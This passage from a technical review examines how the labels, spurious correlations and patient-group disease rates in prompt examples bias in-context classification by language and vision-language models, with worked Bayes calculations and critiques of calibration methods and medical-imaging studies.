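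Calibration with "N/A" also produces an equal split, but on the empty input instead of the queries. If the empty input is neutral, the correction gives the right threshold for equally common classes, which is 0 in this example. Accuracy on the unbalanced queries would then stay at 84%, compared with the 92% possible with the true rates and 64% after Batch Calibration. The safer method depends on whether the user has more reason to doubt that the empty input is neutral or that the classes are equally common. Zhou, Wan and colleagues also offer a variant of Batch Calibration that fits one extra parameter to labelled data, which could limit the loss of accuracy if those data had the same mix of labels as the queries.

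Reif and Schwartz instead estimate the bias from the examples already in the prompt. They leave out one example at a time, have the model classify it using the others, and use the resulting probabilities to correct for the bias. With 8 or 16 examples, this left less label bias than the other methods they compared. The approach is weaker when the label mix is extreme. In a 7:1 prompt, leaving out the only example of the rare class means the model has to classify it without seeing any example of that class.

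Retrieval makes the bias harder to correct because each query gets its own examples and therefore its own mix of labels. Measuring the bias separately for each prompt multiplies the number of model calls. Surprise Calibration, a method by Tan and colleagues, avoids this by measuring how unexpected each example's label is as the model processes the prompt. A small neural network turns the sequence of surprise values into a correction for each label. With three retrieved examples, the method raised average accuracy by 4.6 points for the smaller Qwen model and 3.5 for the larger. But the network needs labelled training data, and a user with enough of it could instead train a classifier or put more examples in the prompt.

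It is also less clear that the mix of labels should be corrected when examples are retrieved for their similarity to the query. If seven of the eight patches most similar to a query show tumours, the query probably does too. Cancelling the influence of the mix would then discard useful information about that image. The base-rate argument applies in full only when the user chose the examples without looking at the query.

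### When only the written answer is available

All of these corrections need the label probabilities, as does CALIN, a calibration method for medical images and patient groups, but commercial services do not always provide them. The written answer alone does not show whether a patch labelled "tumour" was a clear case or crossed the threshold only because of the 7:1 prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, but such numbers can be useless for reweighting. In one of their published cases, the open model Qwen-VL labelled a picture of sunflowers "flower" when "sunflower" was among the choices, and gave a confidence of 1, which reweighting leaves at 1 whatever the ratio of the label rates.

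Users can still choose the examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing them with the expected distribution of the queries in mind. A balanced prompt suits balanced queries. For unbalanced queries, a prompt with the same label mix should work better, according to the threshold argument. For rare conditions, this advice conflicts with the need to show the model what each class looks like. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a random draw of eight examples will contain no case of it 92% of the time.

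## When the examples fit a wrong rule as well as the right one

A prompt with four tumour patches and four normal ones has balanced labels but can still mislead a model. If every tumour patch comes from hospital A and every normal patch from hospital B, and the hospitals' stains differ in colour, then a rule based on the cells and a rule based on stain colour both fit all eight labels. The examples don't show which rule the user intends, a problem called underdetermination. It matters when the queries include tumours from hospital B, which the stain rule would label normal.

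### Why more examples don't break the tie

Bayes' rule gives the odds of the cell rule over the stain rule:

odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the labels under the cell rule ÷ probability of the labels under the stain rule).

Suppose both rules allow for wrong labels 5% of the time. Each label in the prompt then has a probability of 95% under either rule, so every example multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1. A model that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the rule based on the cells keeps those odds however many such examples the prompt contains.

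If the prompt also contains one counterexample, a tumour patch from hospital B, that patch's label has a probability of 95% under the cell rule and 5% under the stain rule. The odds in favour of the cell rule rise by a factor of 19, to 171 to 1. Even if a model started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the stain rule, this one example would shift them to about 2 to 1 in favour of the cell rule.

Before a model sees any examples, its training and the wording of the prompt make some rules more likely than others. Huang and colleagues distinguish tasks that make sense without examples, such as ordinary questions about a picture, from tasks that only the examples define, such as recognising an invented category. A prompt that asks whether a patch shows "normal" or "tumour" is the first kind, and its wording already makes the cell rule more likely. If the labels are invented words, only tendencies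 the model acquired in training can lead it to choose one rule over the other when the examples fit both.

Ties also arise by accident. Suppose half of all patches have a fold in them, and folds have nothing to do with the label. In a prompt with one example per class, this feature has a 1 in 2 chance of separating the two classes perfectly. The chance falls to 1 in 8 with two examples per class and 1 in 128 with four. If the images have 100 independent features of this kind, about 50 will fit the labels in a two-example prompt, 12 or 13 in a four-example prompt, and on average less than one in an eight-example prompt. Longer prompts therefore remove most accidental ties, but they can't remove a tie that comes from the source of the images.

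The tie is exact only if the model detects both features equally well. If it mistakes a tumour for normal tissue in one of the eight patches, that patch counts as evidence against the cell rule. The odds then shift from 9 to 1 in favour of the cell rule to 19 to 9, or about 2 to 1, in favour of the stain rule. This risk is greatest on hard tasks, such as finding small tumours, which are harder to see than stains.

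Apart from such misreadings, the account predicts that the examples do no harm. They don't change the relative odds of the two rules, so a model that would have relied on the cells without examples should still do so. If accuracy drops below the zero-shot level on images the model can read well, the drop must have another cause.

### Copying the most similar example

The model may copy the label of the example that looks most like the query, which Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) call the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. They tested two text-only models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, on product reviews by including the query itself among the examples with the wrong label. GPT-J repeated that label 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. With ordinary examples, GPT-J mislabelled only about 16% of these reviews.

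Lyu and colleagues also found a weaker effect when the examples were similar to the query but not identical to it. Replacing the examples' labels with random ones made little difference when the examples were random reviews, but hurt performance much more when they were the query's nearest neighbours.

If the queries reverse the pairing of hospital and diagnosis in the examples, every query can mislead the model in this way. Suppose the query is a tumour patch from hospital B. All the examples with the same stain are normal, and all the tumour examples have a different stain. If the stain affects overall similarity more than the cells do, the most similar example has the wrong label. The same is true for normal patches from hospital A. A model that only copied the label of the most similar example would therefore score close to 0% on these queries, far worse than guessing.

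In practice, a model would probably combine copying with its own reading of the image. Suppose copying divides the odds of the correct label by three. For a clear image with odds of 9 to 1, the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the answer is still right. For an unclear image with odds of 1.5 to 1, they fall to 1 to 2 and the answer is wrong. Copying therefore mostly harms unclear images, as an unbalanced label mix does. But an unbalanced mix pushes all queries towards the same label, whereas copying pushes tumours towards "normal" and normal patches towards "tumour", so calibration that moves one threshold for all queries can't correct both kinds of error.

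Retrieval can make matters worse. If the encoder matches patches by their stain, all the retrieved examples may have the same wrong label.

### Reversed pairings in images

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V and Gemini with fully reversed pairings of this kind. The conference paper repeats the numbers of the 2024 version, so they describe the older models. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Examples | Coloured MNIST | DomainNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | HAM10000 |
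|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0 | 89.6 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4V | 2 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 86.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4V | 4 | 78.4 | 93.0 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4V | 8 | 80.3 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 46.9 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 51.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini | 2 | 64.1 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 52.0 | 62.6 |
| Gemini | 4 | 56.3 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 52.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemini | 8 | 58.3 | 86.0 | 93.6 | 54.1 | 64.6 |

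GPT-4V's accuracy on coloured digits dropped from 89.6% with no examples to 49.0% with two, then recovered to 80.3% with eight. Gemini's accuracy on wildlife photographs dropped from 92.9% with no examples to 78.6% with two, then rose to 93.6% with eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong spurious correlations in the examples can substantially threaten generalisation.

The table as a whole supports a weaker conclusion. Of the 30 results with examples, 9 are below the zero-shot result for the same model and dataset and 21 are above it. The average change is a gain of 0.1 points. Four of the falls and three of the rises exceed 10 points. Except on the digits, nearly all of GPT-4V's scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 queries per dataset. Each score would then have a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

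The lowest scores also don't look like those of a model that had adopted the wrong rule, because such a model would score close to 0% on reversed queries. GPT-4V's accuracy on Camelyon17 stayed between 47% and 55%, so nothing suggests that it sorted the patches by hospital. Its 49.0% on the digits is about what it would score by giving every query the same answer, if the two classes were equally common. A bias towards the last label in the prompt could produce that result even if the model ignored colour.

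GPT-4V could also have relied on colour only some of the time. If it went by colour on 45% of the queries and answered the rest as accurately as before, it would score 0.55 × 89.6% ≈ 49%. Accuracy for each class could separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report only overall accuracy. A model that always gave the same answer would get one class right and the other wrong, while one that sometimes went by colour would do worse on both.

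The recovery is also harder to explain than the drop. Six more examples with the same pairing still fit both rules, and they give a model that copies more images to copy from. But as a prompt grows, wrong rules are less likely to fit every example by accident, and the last label usually matters less. The drop with two examples may therefore have come much more from having so few examples than from the correlation that Zhang and colleagues planted.

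For the digits, the design may not have reversed the colours. The 2024 version lists the domains of coloured MNIST as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, which in the usual version of the dataset are the rates at which colour and label disagree. Zhang and colleagues don't say which two domains they used. If colour and label mostly agree in one and mostly disagree in the other, taking one class from each would make both classes mostly red in the prompt and mostly green among the queries, or the other way round. That would be a domain shift, with no link between colour and label to mislead the model.

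Comparing experiments gives the best hint that the reversed pairing did some harm. On HAM10000, eight examples raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points when they were matched or came from another domain. With the reversed pairing, they raised it by only 2.0 points for GPT-4V and 5.9 for Gemini. Accuracy can therefore rise above zero-shot and still be far below what better examples would give. But the queries probably differed between these experiments, as the zero-shot scores did, so the gap doesn't measure the size of the harm.

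### How to measure the cost of the correlation

The missing condition is a prompt in which hospital and diagnosis are unrelated, tested on the same queries. With eight examples, this crossed prompt would have two patches for each combination of hospital and diagnosis. The correlated prompt would have four tumour patches from hospital A and four normal ones from hospital B. Both prompts would then contain four examples of each label and four from each hospital. The accuracy lost to the correlation is the accuracy with the crossed prompt minus the accuracy with the correlated one.

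The queries should also cover all four combinations of class and stain, so that some follow the pairing in the correlated prompt and others reverse it. Suppose the crossed prompt gave 80% accuracy on both groups. If the correlated prompt gave 92% on the queries that follow the pairing and 60% on those that reverse it, the model would be using the stain. If it gave 70% on both, the correlated examples would be less informative, perhaps because they show each class in only one stain. Zhang and colleagues tested only reversed queries, on which accuracy would fall under either explanation.

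The experiment also needs a zero-shot run, and a further run with invented label words would show which rule the model tends to follow when the label wording gives no hint. The experiment would take more queries than Zhang and colleagues seem to have used. For two independent scores of around 80%, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points with 100 queries each and 2.5 points with 500 each. Testing both prompts on the same queries should reduce the error further.

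### Earlier evidence from text

Researchers had already run versions of this experiment on text. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) used prompts of four labelled texts and added a cue, either a word or a neutral sentence such as "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one particular label. They then added the same cue to queries with a different label. On film reviews, the cue sentence lowered the accuracy of the language model OPT-13B from 96.0% to 62.3%. In another test, GPT2-large's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below chance, so it must have been using the cue.

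Tang and colleagues also ran two controls. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points in nearly all cases when only the prompt examples contained the cue, and by less than 4 points when only the queries did. The drop therefore came from combining the altered examples with the altered queries, which is what a test of spurious correlation needs to establish.

They report that larger models depended more on the cue. The OPT models followed this pattern on SST2, a set of film reviews, where the cue sentence lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 21.8 points and the 13-billion-parameter model's by 33.7. But on product reviews, the largest model's score fell the least, by 34.6 points compared with 49 to 59 for the three smaller ones.

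One of their findings is better explained by the model copying an example's label than by it choosing between rules. In prompts of eight examples, the cue did more harm when it appeared in one example than when it appeared in four. When only one example has the cue, several others have the same label without it, which shows that the label doesn't depend on the cue. But that one example stands out as the match for a query with the cue, and a model that copies will repeat its label.

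Examples can fit a wrong rule even when nobody has tampered with the text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, the model has to judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average result over many bets like it. In all ten examples given to the model, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost, so judging by the outcome gave the same answers as judging by expected value.

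The two rules gave different answers to the queries. In one query, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, takes the bet and wins. The expected value is −47 + 0.3 = −46.7 dollars, so David made a bad decision, but the outcome rule labels it a good one because he won. Small models answered at random. Many larger ones scored below chance, which suggests that they had learned to use the outcome but could not yet work out the expected value, or did not do so. GPT-4 did well, and in Google's PaLM series accuracy fell with size and then rose again, perhaps because the largest models could apply the expected-value rule.

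Another winning task, Repetitive Algebra, shows copying more directly. Each prompt has nine equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, and then a query whose answer is 39. Models that copied the most recent answer got the query wrong, and in several series the larger models copied it more often. GPT-4 was almost perfect on this task as well.

In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They compared prompting with fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to the task. The prompted models were LLaMA and Alpaca, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned models were versions of the much smaller RoBERTa. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and answering questions about a passage. Each task had an ordinary dataset with known spurious correlations and at least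 one adversarial dataset built without them.

Weber and colleagues ran a follow-up test with the control that Zhang and colleagues left out. They kept the adversarial queries fixed and took the examples from either the ordinary or the adversarial data. The source of the examples made little difference for the prompted models, but the fine-tuned models did much worse after training on the ordinary data than on the adversarial data. In-context learning was thus less sensitive to the correlations, although the prompted models were less accurate overall.

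This result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' result because the correlations differ in strength. In an ordinary dataset, a cue might match the label 70% of the time. Only 17% of prompts with five random examples would then lack a counterexample. Fine-tuning uses far more data, which makes even a loose correlation easy to detect. Tang and colleagues, McKenzie and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all used prompts in which the correlation had no exceptions. A prompt seems most dangerous when the way its examples are chosen makes the correlation perfect, for instance when a user takes all the tumour slides from one hospital's archive and all the normal ones from another.

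### Multimodal research since 2025

Recent work on multimodal models gives reasons to expect similar problems, but little of it repeats the controlled tests. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes copied answers from the examples instead of learning from them. In its review of earlier work, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) lists copying, matching and majority voting as possible sources of the gains from examples.

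*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* also criticises tests in which the examples teach a model to flip its answers or to reply "I don't know". A model can learn either pattern from the text of the examples without looking at the images, so the examples fit a text-only rule as well as a visual one. A test of visual learning therefore has to include examples that a text-only rule would get wrong.

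According to *Beyond Surface Imitation* (2026), models working on harder tasks may imitate the answers in the examples without following the reasoning that led to them. The paper argues that the examples should guide the reasoning more explicitly and that selecting them better is not enough.

Other studies concern spurious correlations that models learn in training rather than from the prompt. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation behind GPT-4o's errors on real images, and the best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Prompt examples that fit two rules equally well can't be the cause of these correlations, but the correlations could affect which rule a model prefers when the examples fit both.

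In *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation*, He, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent shortcuts through the wording of the prompt. They looked at why a robot system failed at simulated tasks such as moving a particular object. In the task they analysed, about 60% of the failures came from misrecognised images, and the model often chose the second-best match. To address this, they first ask the model which objects in the scene are easy to confuse and which details distinguish them. They then include its answer in a second prompt that they use to have the model identify the object and justify its choice.

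With GPT-4o, the average success rate over 12 tasks rose from 81.2% to 85.5% in tests where only the placement of the objects was new, and from 80.2% to 84.9% in tests where the objects themselves were new. The largest gain in the placement test was 12.3 points, and performance on one task fell slightly. He and colleagues attribute the original errors to shortcut learning. However, the study has no labelled counterexamples, and it doesn't reverse any correlation between examples and queries. The model also gets an extra round of reasoning, which might have helped regardless of the question. The results show that asking about confusable details can improve recognition, but not that it stops a model from following a misleading feature.

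### Counterexamples and crossed prompts

The most direct remedy is to add examples that the wrong rule mislabels. In the calculation above, a single tumour patch from hospital B was enough. Real models respond much less to such examples, at least in text. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples in which two features fitted the labels equally well. For instance, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants. They then measured how often the models followed each feature on queries where the two pointed to different labels.

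Without further help, both the original GPT-3 and the version trained to follow instructions relied much more on sentiment than on features such as topic or length. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original often relied on superficial features, while the instruction-trained version relied on meaning. When classifying comments as toxic or harmless, neither version clearly relied on one feature more than another.

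Si and colleagues then replaced eight of the sixteen examples with counterexamples. With a 5% error rate, eight counterexamples should multiply the odds of the intended rule by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. When the intended rule was the less usual one, the share of cases in which the instruction-trained model followed it rose only from 30.5% to 51.6%. The model was still about as likely to follow the rule it had followed more often before, though half of the examples now contradicted it.

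A crossed prompt goes further than adding one counterexample, and it addresses copying as well. Compare three prompts of eight, and look at the examples that share the stain of a tumour query from hospital B:

| Prompt | Tumour, hospital A | Normal, hospital A | Tumour, hospital B | Normal, hospital B | Same-stain examples with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 of 4 |
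| One counterexample | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Crossed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |

If a model compared the rules by their probability, one counterexample would be enough for it to prefer the right one. But with only one, a model that copies labels from images with the same stain would still find mostly wrong labels. In the crossed prompt, those images carry each label equally often, so the stain no longer favours either label and the answer can depend on the cells. The crossed prompt also has equal numbers of each label overall, so it doesn't introduce a label shift.

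Crossing requires images of every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional two-valued feature. With hospital, microscope and sex of the patient, each with two values, there are 16 combinations including the label. Simple correlations can be removed with fewer. Eight well-chosen images can balance the label against each of up to six two-valued features, although some combination of features will still fit the labels. In medicine, the harder part may be finding the images. If the disease is rare in one patient group, the available data may contain almost no images of that group with the disease.

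If hospital B has no labelled tumour patches but hospital A has both classes, all eight examples can come from hospital A. The stain is then the same in every example, so the examples no longer fit a rule that predicts the label from the stain. The drawback is a domain shift for queries from hospital B. The gains that Zhang and colleagues found on HAM10000 weakly support this choice. When neither hospital has both classes, the user can try to remove the stain difference by converting the images to grey or standardising the stain. This works only if the hospitals' images don't also differ in other visible ways.

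### Naming the right feature

Text can indicate which rule is intended without any new images. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, naming the intended feature in an instruction raised the instruction-trained model's use of the less usual feature by 24.2 points on average. It did not help the original GPT-3, which used that feature slightly less often. Adding a short explanation to every example, such as that a review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1, worked better for both, with gains of 33.8 points for the instruction-trained model and 14.3 for the original GPT-3.

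The choice of label words can matter even more. In the test with pairs of sentences, the two features were whether one sentence follows from the other and whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. When the labels were 0 and 1, the instruction-trained model went by the type of text in 28.7% of cases. Labels that named the types raised this to 95.5%, whereas eight counterexamples raised it only to 66.0%. But label words didn't help when the intended feature was sentence length or the number of words the two sentences shared. They seem to help most with features that a model already links to the words.

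For the tissue patches, this favours the labels "tumour" and "normal" over "class 1" and "class 2", and explanations that describe the cells. An instruction could add that the slides come from two laboratories and that stain colour is irrelevant. Si and colleagues told the model which feature to use, not which to ignore, so their results support describing the cells more directly than warning about colour. Neither has had a controlled test on images with a reversed pairing. Another approach is to train the model to resist spurious features in its prompts, which requires access to the weights.

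In an instruction, users can name only the features they have noticed. The best protection against the others is to draw examples at random within each class, from a collection where every source includes both classes. With four or more examples per class, a wrong rule will then rarely fit all the examples by chance.

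## Disease rates and patient groups in medical prompts

A medical prompt can have balanced labels overall and still link a disease to one group of patients. Suppose a prompt has photographs of eight skin lesions, four on light skin and four on dark skin. Three of the light-skin lesions and one of the dark-skin lesions are malignant. Half the labels are "malignant", but the malignancy rate is 75% for light skin and 25% for dark skin. If both rates are 50% among the queries, each group has its own label shift. The prompt also creates a spurious correlation shift, because skin tone predicts the label in the prompt but not among the queries.

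A patient's group can be real evidence about a disease, unlike the colour of a stain, because prevalence (the share of people who have the disease) often differs by age, sex or ancestry. It therefore helps a model to follow each group's disease rate in the prompt if those rates match the rates among the queries, as with the overall label mix.

### One prompt, two thresholds

By the base-rate argument, a model that adopts both rates applies a different threshold to each group. With bell curves centred at ±1, as in the earlier example, the threshold drops to −0.55 for light skin and rises to 0.55 for dark skin. On balanced queries, this gives the following results:

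| Group | Malignancy rate in the prompt | Cancers missed | Benign lesions called malignant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 75% | 6% | 33% | 81% |
| Dark skin | 25% | 33% | 6% | 81% |

The model misses more than five times as many cancers in dark skin, but a test that compares only accuracy would not detect this because accuracy is the same in both groups. Calibration with a single empty input would not remove the difference, because it moves both thresholds in the same direction.

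### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether commercial models pick up disease rates for patient groups from a prompt. It scored the written answers of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt contained several queries, as in the many-example study by Jiang and colleagues.

The skin images came from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a dataset with biopsy-proven labels and skin tones recorded on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Xu and colleagues kept 208 images of types I and II and 207 of types V and VI, leaving out the middle types to sharpen the contrast. About a quarter of the lesions in each group were malignant. They used 104 images as queries and drew examples from the other 311.

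The X-rays came from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest images from 65,240 patients. The researchers took examples from 400 patients and queries from another 100. Both sets had equal numbers of men and women, and half of each sex had a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

The first experiment kept the number of examples fixed and raised the share of positive labels. The share of positive predictions rose almost linearly with it, apart from two outliers on CheXpert when every example was positive. This is direct evidence of majority label bias in multimodal models. Claude refused to answer so many X-ray queries that Xu and colleagues left out its CheXpert results.

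The second experiment varied the rates within each group while keeping the number of examples constant. It compared two differences:

gap in the prompt = share of positive labels in group 1 − share in group 0,

gap in the predictions = share of group 1 queries called positive − share of group 0 queries called positive.

For most combinations of model and dataset, the gap in the predictions grew with the gap in the prompt. Xu and colleagues call this effect "group majority label bias". The prediction gap reached about 30 percentage points between skin tones and about 10 between the sexes. For comparison, the two thresholds in the worked example turn a 50-point gap in the prompt into a gap of about 27 points in the predictions.

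The 30-point gap may not be entirely due to the prompt, because Gemini already called dark-skin lesions malignant about 20 points more often than light-skin ones when given no examples. The change in the gap is therefore better evidence of the prompt's effect than the gap's largest value. Each condition had three runs with different examples and orders. The researchers told the paper's reviewers that most of the changes were statistically significant but some were not, including one of the X-ray results.

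### Whether the models recognise the group

A model can apply different rates to men and women only if it can distinguish them in the images. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains why the effect was weaker on X-rays. Without examples, the models identified skin type very accurately but identified sex from X-rays poorly. Even their best results for sex, with up to 50 examples, were generally much lower than for skin type.

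A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model assigns the right group to a share q of patients, both in the examples and among the queries, and the groups are equally large. Its mistakes blur the two rates, and the average difference between the rates it applies is

gap in the prompt × (2q − 1)².

The share of the gap that remains falls from 81% when q is 95% to 16% when q is 70%. Differences in recognition could therefore produce a contrast as large as the one between 30 and 10 points.

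However, a reviewer of the paper by Xu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o seemed better than the other models at recognising sex, yet its pneumothorax predictions varied less with the prompt. The researchers replied that safety training may make the model less likely to use sex in a diagnosis. This is plausible, but it makes the recognition account hard to test, because either poor recognition or safety training could explain a weak effect. The two datasets also differ in their images, diseases and how common the disease is.

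Sex is visible in chest X-rays. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read it from the features of three image encoders on CheXpert, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 1.00. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness in CXR Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a model that can identify a patient's group doesn't necessarily use it in diagnosis. All three models refused to name a patient's race from an X-ray, but they may still have used it when looking for disease.

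A better test would be to repeat the experiment with the patient's sex written next to every X-ray. If poor recognition of sex was the problem, the predictions should then follow the group rates more closely. Xu and colleagues did not try this, and they acknowledge that their work doesn't establish a mechanism.

### Balanced examples can still open a gap

A third experiment varied only the number of examples. The groups had equal disease rates in the prompt, and these rates matched those of the queries. GPT-4o showed almost no difference between skin tones without examples, but with more examples it called dark-skin lesions malignant about 10 percentage points more often than light-skin ones. Gemini's gap of about 20 points without examples shrank slightly as examples were added. On the X-rays, neither model developed a clear difference between men and women. Xu and colleagues again excluded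 Claude because of its refusals.

Equal label rates within each group therefore don't guarantee equal predictions. Something other than a difference in the prompt's label rates must have caused the gap. GPT-4o might have learned features that occur more often in dark skin regardless of the diagnosis, or the examples might have activated an association from its training. The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

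The researchers also measured how GPT-4o's F1 score changed in each group. F1 combines missed cancers with false positives:

F1 = 2 × cancers found ÷ (2 × cancers found + false positives + cancers missed).

As the number of examples grew, F1 rose for dark skin and fell for light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both. This suggests that the groups did not mainly benefit from examples of their own skin tone, since F1 for light skin fell even when all the examples showed light skin.

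F1 can fall even if GPT-4o is no worse at telling cancers from benign lesions. Suppose a quarter of the lesions are malignant and the images are hard to classify, so that the model's scores for malignant and benign lesions follow bell curves centred at 0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the threshold from the best value for equally common classes to the best value for a 25% malignancy rate raises accuracy from 69% to 78% but lowers F1 from 0.53 to 0.38. The model ranks the lesions as before but calls fewer of them malignant. GPT-4o's threshold for lesions on light skin could have risen in this way, and F1 alone can't rule that out.

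Sampling error is also large. With about 52 queries per skin-tone group, a 10-point gap amounts to about five images. Only about 12 lesions in each group were malignant. If a model found six of them and had six false positives, finding one more would raise F1 from 0.50 to 0.56. Xu and colleagues argue that average predictions depend less on the choice of test images than accuracy does. This is a good reason to trust changes measured on the same images, but it doesn't show that the gap would be as large on other patients' images, and it doesn't apply to F1.

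All three models are also several generations old. Newer models still show group differences in a related setting without labelled examples. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups, while prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning produced none. A count of significant results doesn't show how large the differences were, and no one has tested whether such reasoning protects against misleading group rates in labelled examples.

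### Correcting each group separately with CALIN

If the prompt biases each patient group differently, a correction method can measure each group's bias separately. *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness in MLLM Few-Shot In-Context Learning* (Shen, Szeto and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, CALIN. It needs no training or validation data, but it needs the model's label probabilities and the patient's group, which the prompt states in words.

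CALIN extends the empty-input calibration of Zhao and colleagues. For photographs of the retina and a diagnosis of glaucoma, an eye disease, it works as follows:

1. Keep the examples and ask a null query without an image: "Does an arbitrary fundus show glaucoma?" (The fundus is the back of the eye.) Record the probability p₀(y) of each label y.
2. Invert these probabilities to get the population weights, u(y) = 1 ÷ p₀(y).
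3. Ask a null query for each group a, such as "Does an arbitrary fundus of a male show glaucoma?", and invert the answers to get the group weights s_a(y).
4. Pull the group weights towards the population weights, more strongly where the two differ greatly.
5. For a real query, multiply each label's probability by the final weight for the patient's group. A softmax function then converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest one gives the label.

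The formula for step 4 is

c_a(y) = u(y) + (s_a(y) − u(y)) · exp(−|s_a(y) − u(y)| ÷ √(α + 1)),

where α is the largest difference between group and population weights for any group and label. The purpose is to limit the damage from an unreliable group query, since mentioning a patient's sex or age adds meaning to a question that should have none.

Suppose the model gives glaucoma a probability of 60% on the general null query and 80% on the query about older patients. The population weights are 1.67 for glaucoma and 2.5 for healthy, and the group weights are 1.25 and 5. If no other group differs more, α is 2.5 and the final weights are about 1.33 and 3.16. The model would then label an older patient's image as glaucoma only if its original glaucoma probability were above 70%. The threshold would be 60% with the population weights alone and 80% with the group weights alone.

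Shen and colleagues tested CALIN on GPT-4o-mini with four randomly chosen examples. The tasks were glaucoma in PAPILA (364 test patients), malignant skin lesions in HAM10000 (1,062) and fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays (1,062). Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. The gap columns give the average difference in this error between groups, in percentage points:

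| Dataset | Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Uncorrected | 78.30 | 19.13 | 4.84 | 19.37 | 15.15 |
| PAPILA | CALIN | 78.57 | 5.97 | 1.53 | 9.52 | 6.14 |
| HAM10000 | Uncorrected | 74.76 | 23.70 | 5.01 | 30.25 | 20.66 |
| HAM10000 | CALIN | 74.76 | 2.68 | 4.43 | 3.14 | 3.11 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Uncorrected | 66.38 | 28.09 | 4.92 | 23.28 | 16.33 |
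| MIMIC-CXR | CALIN | 68.55 | 17.12 | 3.65 | 1.60 | 3.48 |

The improvement is mostly in the confidence scores. Accuracy did not change on HAM10000, and on PAPILA only one more patient was classified correctly. Better confidence scores are useful, for instance if a hospital sends uncertain cases to a doctor. But groups with similar calibration can still have different error rates. On a scale where 100 means the groups have equal rates of true and false positives, the PAPILA score rose only from 20.0 to 34.4.

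Part of the improvement might be unrelated to patient groups, because the softmax in step 5 changes confidence even when the null queries show no bias. With two labels and null probabilities of 50%, it lowers a confidence of 100% to 88%. This helps an overconfident model whatever the cause. The experiments include no method that simply lowers all confidence scores. A reviewer of the paper by Shen and colleagues called the baselines weak, and the researchers replied that no established baselines existed for this problem.

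Shen and colleagues also tested the two kinds of weights separately on HAM10000. The population weights alone barely reduced the calibration error, from 23.7 to 22.6. The group weights alone reduced it to 14.1 but lowered accuracy by almost 10 points, to 64.9%. Combining them worked far better than using either alone. They tested only one model, with one small set of random examples per dataset, and list other models and combinations of examples as open questions.

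### Equal probabilities and unequal disease rates

CALIN requires the null query to give every label the same probability, on the grounds that nobody can know the diagnosis without seeing the image. But some diagnoses are still more likely than others. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, the best estimates without an image are 30% for an older patient and 10% for a younger one.

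Removing these expectations can make the predictions worse. Suppose a certain kind of image is twice as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. By Bayes' rule, an older patient with such an image has a 46% probability of disease, and a younger one has 18%. If a correction first sets the expectation for both groups to 50%, the probability becomes 67% for both, which is much too high, especially for the younger patient. CALIN's blending and softmax change the numbers but not the direction of the error.

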